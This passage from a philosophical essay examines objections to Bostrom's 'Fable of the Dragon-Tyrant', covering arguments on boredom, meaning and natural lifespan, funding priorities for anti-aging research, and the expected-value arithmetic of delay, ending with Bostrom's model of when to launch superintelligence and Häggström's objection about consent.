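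The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of the worry about boredom in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who drank an elixir and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent to everything, and she finally refuses the elixir and dies. Williams thinks this would eventually happen to anyone. In his view, people keep going because they have desires that give them a reason to be alive, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child. An endless life would use up everything a person with a fixed character could want, but if their character keeps changing, the person who enjoys the distant future will have little in common with the one who hoped for it.

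Williams is a poor example of a deathist, because he holds that anyone who still has such desires has reason to regard death as an evil. His argument is about endless life and does not count against living to 160. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer has replied that some pleasures, such as music and good food, stay enjoyable if people leave enough time between them.

### Doubt and devotion

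Levin agrees with Kass that people should not pursue agelessness, but she thinks his confidence is no more justified than Bostrom's. She uses Immanuel Kant's theory of knowledge to argue that we can think of our existence only as something that unfolds in time and ends. If we take away the end, we know what the new existence would lack but not what it would be like. Nobody can then say it would be better, so governments have no rational basis for making it a priority.

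For individual choices, she draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who asks whether you should become a vampire if you could. You cannot know what being a vampire would be like, or what you would care about afterwards, so you cannot weigh the choice. Before having a child you can at least talk to parents, but nobody can tell you what it is like to have stopped aging.

The charge of bias does not apply to Levin's argument, because she never says that our present lifespan is best or that an ageless one would be worse. But her argument covers less than it seems to. Levin accepts that we can understand a merely longer life, such as an average of 90 years, and that people who didn't age could still die in accidents. Their lives would therefore almost certainly end, so we could reasonably call them longer lives. They would also live one year at a time, and we already know what another healthy year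 is like. Levin can reply that ending aging would change the rest of life too, because knowing that our commitments won't last partly shapes them. This is plausible for someone aged 300, but much less so for an 81-year-old deciding whether to avoid Alzheimer's disease.

Moeller, Shorrocks and Lemna (2025), in *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, offer a positive reason to accept a natural lifespan. They are replying to the philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden, who wants people to be able to live as long as they like. For the sake of argument, they grant him a pill that stops aging at about 25. They observe that many people find meaning in self-giving love, which means serving another person's good and counting oneself fortunate to do so. A teacher who devotes years to her students gives them some of her limited time, and knowing that it is limited can make the gift mean more to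 her.

People also find meaning in limits they choose for themselves. Someone could have five spouses, but many prefer to commit to one. Love is hard work even for the young, so a person might reasonably want to know roughly how much of that work lies ahead, as a runner wants to know the length of a race. Moeller and colleagues also fear that choosing when to die would harm a marriage. They imagine a 225-year-old telling their spouse of 190 years that death now seems preferable.

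All this supports having some limit, but Moeller and colleagues concede that 200 or 300 years might serve as well as the 100 they discuss. The charge of bias is stronger against their defense of 100 in particular. They cite data showing that nearly 70 percent of Americans would like to die between the ages of 78 and 100, but we would expect this if people had adapted to the lives available to them. They also point out that some people have found a natural lifespan sufficient for a complete life, and that nobody can yet say this of a much longer one. That is a fair reason for caution, and it need not come from bias.

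Moeller and colleagues claim only that a person might reasonably make this choice. Someone can decline the pill out of love and still want other people to have it. But the king's advisor wants the king not to build the missile, and without it nobody would have a choice.

### The boy, the insult and the silent dragon

Some critics object less to Bostrom's conclusion than to how he persuades readers of it. Alloun (2024), in *Le conte transhumaniste de Nick Bostrom*, argues that readers expect a debate at the hearing, but the boy appears from nowhere, a sage gives up his turn to speak, and emotion replaces argument. The grandmother and the gingerbread make readers feel closer to the boy than they have to any other character. Alloun concludes that the fable reduces a complicated dispute to a fight between good and evil, and he sees a propagandist's intention in it.

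Alloun's criticism is partly unfair. The lead scientist makes her case before the boy speaks, and several people speak after him. Bostrom also sets out his argument in plain prose after the story, where readers can check it. But Alloun is right that nobody at the hearing makes a good case for the other side. The audience cannot work out what the advisor means, so it has nothing to weigh against the boy's tears.

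Bostrom defends the scene by arguing that the boy, though inarticulate, points to the central fact that the dragon destroys people. That is the most important fact, and the advisor's talk of dignity hides it. A child's grief is also good evidence of what is lost when someone dies. But the boy's testimony can't settle what would follow from killing the dragon, or whether a limit to life has some value of its own. Similarly, a child's sincere complaint that a needle is bad can't settle whether the child should be vaccinated.

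*Strategies for Colonizing Death* (2025), an article in the journal *Religions*, makes a different complaint, that "deathist" is an insult that leaves opponents of life extension defending death. This seems right. The word covers both Kass, who has arguments, and a widow who has simply made her peace with death, and it suggests that they make the same error. It also doesn't describe Levin's view, since she opposes the pursuit of agelessness without calling death good.

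The article also treats the dragon as a colonial "other". Because the dragon cannot speak, nobody can negotiate with it, and the engineers may kill it without hesitation, as colonizers subdued the peoples they called savages. This reading is much weaker. Colonizers did wrong because their victims were people whose interests and voices they ignored. Aging, like smallpox, has no interests or voice, so fighting it without negotiation does it no wrong. The dragon in the fable also has many spokesmen, some of whom claim that it has a moral right to be fed. It would be fairer to object to the hate in the dragon's eyes, since aging has no malice.

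Bostrom could correct most of these faults without changing his argument. If he dropped the insult, took the hate out of the dragon's eyes and let the boy speak without crying, the deaths would count for just as much. The advisor's speech is a more serious fault, because Bostrom draws from it the lesson that talk of dignity hides the truth about aging in the real debate. To establish that, he would have to answer the best arguments for a limited life, which the advisor doesn't make.

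## How urgent a cure is, and when waiting is justified

Even if the advisor had lost every argument at the hearing, the king would still have had to decide how much to spend on the missile and what to give up for it. Bostrom's argument gives us compelling reasons to get rid of aging, but we also have compelling reasons to prevent wars and feed hungry children, and we can't put everything first. To show that a cure should take priority, he also needs to show that aging does more harm than the other problems the money could go toward, and that extra money would bring the cure closer.

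### Seventy lives a minute

Seventy deaths a minute comes to about 36.8 million a year. Canada had roughly 32 million people in 2005, so Bostrom's comparison with its population was correct then, though Canada has since grown to about 41 million. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper about AI, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or 118 a minute. Aging kills 59 people a minute if it causes half of those deaths, and 79 if it causes two thirds, so the old estimate still looks about right. But it depends on a judgment about which deaths to attribute to aging, such as that of an 85-year-old who dies of a flu they might well have survived at 30.

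Bostrom infers that delaying a cure by one year would result in an extra year's worth of deaths from aging. This can hold even if the treatment spreads gradually. If a cure took twenty years to spread around the world, a year's delay would push the whole schedule back by a year, and the extra deaths would still total about one year's worth. But the inference holds only if the treatment eventually reaches everyone and is a complete cure. As Holm pointed out, a partial therapy would only postpone deaths.

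### Tigers, snakes and budgets

The king's campaigns against the tiger and the rattlesnakes distract him from the dragon and also use up his money. When his advisors argue against the missile, they tell him that the two campaigns and the second railway have nearly emptied the treasury. The animals had killed very few people, while the dragon eats a hundred thousand a day. Bostrom grants that the king did his people a service by getting rid of the animals, and blames him only for doing it first.

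The king's choice is easy because the kingdom has no other problem of the dragon's size. If children there were also dying of dirty water and he could save them with cheap pipes, his choice would be hard. The next dollar also won't necessarily do the most good on the biggest problem, because a smaller one may be much easier to solve.

The one seventh of the economy that goes to the dragon has a similar weakness as a parallel to health spending. The king's registrars and collectors save nobody, so he could cut their budget without causing any deaths, provided the dragon stayed quiet. But hospitals do save people, and if a government moved money from them to research on aging, some patients would die now so that others might live later.

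Bostrom had small sums in mind, however. *Recent Developments* cites an estimate that about 0.02 percent of spending by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, went to fundamental research on aging. Bostrom suspects that the best level might be at least a hundred times higher. A hundredfold increase would still have taken only 2 percent of the agency's budget. One can accept such an increase without thinking that aging should come before everything else.

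### What money can buy

Bostrom assumes that the sooner a focused research program starts, the sooner it will produce results. In the fable, the lead scientist says extra funding might cut the work to twelve years. That would save three to eight years, or about 110 to 290 million lives at the final rate of tribute.

She can make this estimate because a colleague has already pierced a dragon scale, and the engineers know roughly what they have to build. Nobody can make such an estimate for aging. If a billion-dollar program had a 1 percent chance of bringing a complete cure forward by one year, it would save 368,000 lives on average, at about $2,700 each. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, each life saved would cost $2.7 million. Aging kills the same number of people in both scenarios, so the argument for putting it first depends heavily on how likely the research is to work.

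The expected time for rejuvenating middle-aged mice in the straw poll that Bostrom cites, from de Grey (2004), *Report on the Open Discussion on the Future of Life Extension Research*, was ten to twenty years, a period that ended in about 2024. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey was bolder, seeing a high probability of "robust mouse rejuvenation" within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. He meant tripling the remaining lifespan of mice from a long-lived strain that had already lived two thirds of their normal lifespan. He thought treatments for people were at least 25 years away and possibly a hundred.

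Researchers have made progress since then, but they have not reached that goal. diyhpl.us' *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation*, a summary of a talk de Grey gave in 2025, describes a study of 1,000 middle-aged mice by his LEV Foundation. The researchers combined four treatments: a gene therapy, a drug that clears out worn-out cells, bone marrow from young mice, and rapamycin, a drug known to lengthen the lives of mice. The mice lived about four months longer, roughly what they would have gained from eating less late in life. Mice of that age normally have about a year left, and the researchers aimed to at least double that, so they achieved about a third of their goal. De Grey is encouraged that the treatments' effects added up, and he plans a trial of eight treatments in 2,000 mice.

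According to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, resetting the cells of aged mice has more than doubled their remaining lifespan. That may add only weeks, because an old mouse has little time left. The poll, however, was about middle-aged animals.

Results in people are more limited. In *João Pedro de Magalhães on the Ethics of Longevity*, de Magalhães, a biologist, says that calorie restriction, first demonstrated in 1935, is still the most robust way of extending life, and that dedicated longevity therapies have not changed radically. Some researchers hypothesize that drugs like Ozempic work partly by slowing aging, because they help with more diseases than weight loss and better blood sugar would explain.

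De Grey could answer that his forecast depended on adequate funding. This is a fair point about the early years, since 0.02 percent of the National Institutes of Health's 2004 budget of about $28 billion is less than $6 million. But it has become a weaker excuse as interest and funding have grown. The poll participants have a better defense, because an event they called "not improbable" can fail to happen without proving them wrong. Still, the record gives little reason to expect that money will produce a cure on schedule, as it almost did for the king.

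### Longer lives for those who already live long

In 2007 the ethicists Martien Pijnenburg and Carlo Leget argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that research should not aim to lengthen life beyond the average. They raised objections about justice, the community and the meaning of life, and considered the one about justice the most compelling. Life expectancy was below 40 in a number of African countries, while people in rich countries could expect to live 70 to 80 years. Pijnenburg and Leget asked how we could justify trying to extend the lives of people who already lived longer.

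They did not object to research on the diseases of old age. They thought people have a right to live to the average lifespan, but that years beyond it are an enhancement nobody has a right to.

This distinction is hard to maintain. Research on heart disease and cancer also lengthens the lives of people in rich countries, and Bostrom argues that biologists find no meaningful genetic or molecular difference between normal aging and disease. He replied similarly to Audrey Chapman, who had asked whether it was wrong to study aging while many people lacked clean water. If it is unfair to give healthy years to people who already have many, Chapman should object to cancer research too. And if we want to do more for the poor, we could give up something less important than medicine.

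Medicine can also pursue more than one aim. A government can pay for malaria treatment abroad and research on aging at home, just as it already pays for both vaccines and hip replacements. The gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest countries is still enormous, but it has shrunk. Pijnenburg and Leget put it at 30 to 40 years, while Bostrom's 2026 paper puts it at more than 25. Evidently the gap could narrow while rich countries continued to study aging.

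*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* adds that the answer to unequal access is to widen access, and that preventive treatments should be cheaper to distribute than care for advanced cancer or failing organs. This may be true of a pill, but it is less obviously true of the gene therapy and bone marrow transplants that de Grey's mice received.

Pijnenburg and Leget still have a point about priorities. A government can pursue several aims, but it can't spend the same dollar on two of them, and counting 70 lives lost a minute gives equal weight to the deaths of a five-year-old and a 95-year-old. In 2026, Bostrom discusses how much the years someone has already lived should matter. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the younger one has a stronger claim,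 and more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which makes their claims equal.

But if whole lifespans are what matter, and we give priority to the worse off, someone who will die at 40 has a stronger claim to extra years than someone who will die at 85. Pijnenburg and Leget hold a similar view. It gives us a reason to help the first person when we cannot help both, but it doesn't make research on aging unjust.

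Bostrom has good evidence against the idea that old people need no more time. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

The philosopher Douglas MacLean (2024) goes further than Pijnenburg and Leget. In *Longevity*, he compares a society of long-lived people with one in which more people live shorter lives, and sees no reason to think the first is better. He concludes that countries like the United States and Britain have no justification for spending health money on lengthening the normal lifespan. This doesn't follow if governments have a special duty to people who already exist, much as a hospital has a duty to save its patients even if a new baby could be just as happy.

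### The king's week

The king sends the lead scientist back for a last week of checks, although her team has already checked everything three times. During that week, 700,000 people will die. But if the missile missed, the project would be set back by about four years, and at 100,000 deaths a day, about 146 million people would die in that time.

Say the chance of a miss is *p* if he launches at once and *q* if he waits. On average, launching at once costs *p* × 146 million lives, and waiting costs 700,000 plus *q* × 146 million. Waiting is better if

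*p* − *q* > 700,000 / 146,000,000 ≈ 0.0048.

The extra week has to reduce the chance of failure by about 0.48 percentage points, because a week is about 0.48 percent of four years. The number of people the dragon eats each day doesn't affect this result, since it appears in both numbers.

Whether the king is right therefore depends on how reliable the missile already is. If the chance of a miss is 5 percent, the engineers have to remove about a tenth of that risk in a week, which seems possible. If it is 2 percent, they have to remove almost a quarter, which is a lot to expect after three rounds of checks. If it is below 0.48 percent, even removing all of it wouldn't justify waiting a week. The king can't repeat the argument forever, since every further week has to remove another 0.48 percentage points, and his engineers will find the easy faults first.

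The same method applies to the last train. Stopping it would save a thousand passengers, so the king is right to refuse if a recall would raise the chance of a failed launch by more than about 1 in 146,000. The clerk says the trains often run five minutes late and the dragon won't notice. He may be right, but the king would have to be extremely sure of that to stop the train.

The years of delay before the hearing had no such justification. If the king had started five years earlier, he would have saved more than 140 million people, even at the older tribute of eighty thousand a day. Nobody was testing anything while the petition lay in the basement, so that delay didn't make the missile safer. In the last week the engineers were looking for faults, so waiting had a benefit to weigh against the deaths. The king could therefore consistently regret starting late and still insist on the final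 checks.

### When failure is permanent

Bostrom had already published an argument of this kind about humanity as a whole. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the number of happy people that advanced technology could support if humanity spread through space. Every year of delay in developing that technology means that a vast number of good lives never happen. Yet Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want the most total well-being, should focus on maximizing the chance that humanity ever reaches that future, rather than on reaching it sooner.

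The king's reasoning applies here too, but the possible loss is much larger. A miss would set the king back four years. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a failure of this kind would mean losing the whole future. If that future could last a billion years at a steady value, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by more than one chance in a billion.

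This doesn't count against research on aging, which has no obvious tendency to cause extinction. But someone who gives future people full weight will think preventing extinction should come first, even though they find 36.8 million deaths a year terrible. The fable's urgency depends on giving special weight to people alive now.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) examines when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, if we count only those people. It might cure aging or kill everyone, so he compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent,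 since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. The limit is this high mainly because a cure for aging would add so many years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

He then allows for waiting. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but about one person in forty dies in the meantime. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

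(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk falls by 10 percent of its current value each year, this comes to about 19 percent. At that point, another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, and about two in a hundred people who could have benefited would die waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for different starting risks:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
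|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These results are sensitive to their assumptions. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the advice for a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the advice changes back to launching at once. Nobody knows which row of the table describes our situation. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. In his scenario,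 a developer has 30 months and needs at least 17 months of full effort to bring the risk under a strict limit. If research were half as productive as he assumes, the developer would run out of time.

Bostrom's practical suggestion resembles the king's policy more than the first row of the table does. He would move quickly until the AI exists, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before using it fully, because researchers will learn most once they can test the real system. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says his models don't by themselves support any policy.

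In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want. Häggström cares about future generations, and he expects most people would be appalled by the offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1 percent risk of human extinction. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

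Bostrom replied to similar criticism in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered, and that it can be useful to study one part of ethics at a time. This is a reasonable defense of the paper as philosophy, but it doesn't answer the point about consent, which matters more here than in the fable. If the king's missile misses, his subjects are back where they were, with four more years to wait. If the launch of superintelligence goes wrong, a child loses the 80 years she had ahead of her, partly for the sake of older people who could not wait, and without even the parental consent that a surgeon would need.

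Bostrom writes that this conflict would ease if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years, since the wait would carry less risk of death than ten years do now. One commenter on LessWrong complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of AI safety in great detail. The results in mice suggest that it will not come soon, but even a modest chance of it would strengthen the case for funding research on aging, since a treatment would save lives and give people more time to make AI safe.
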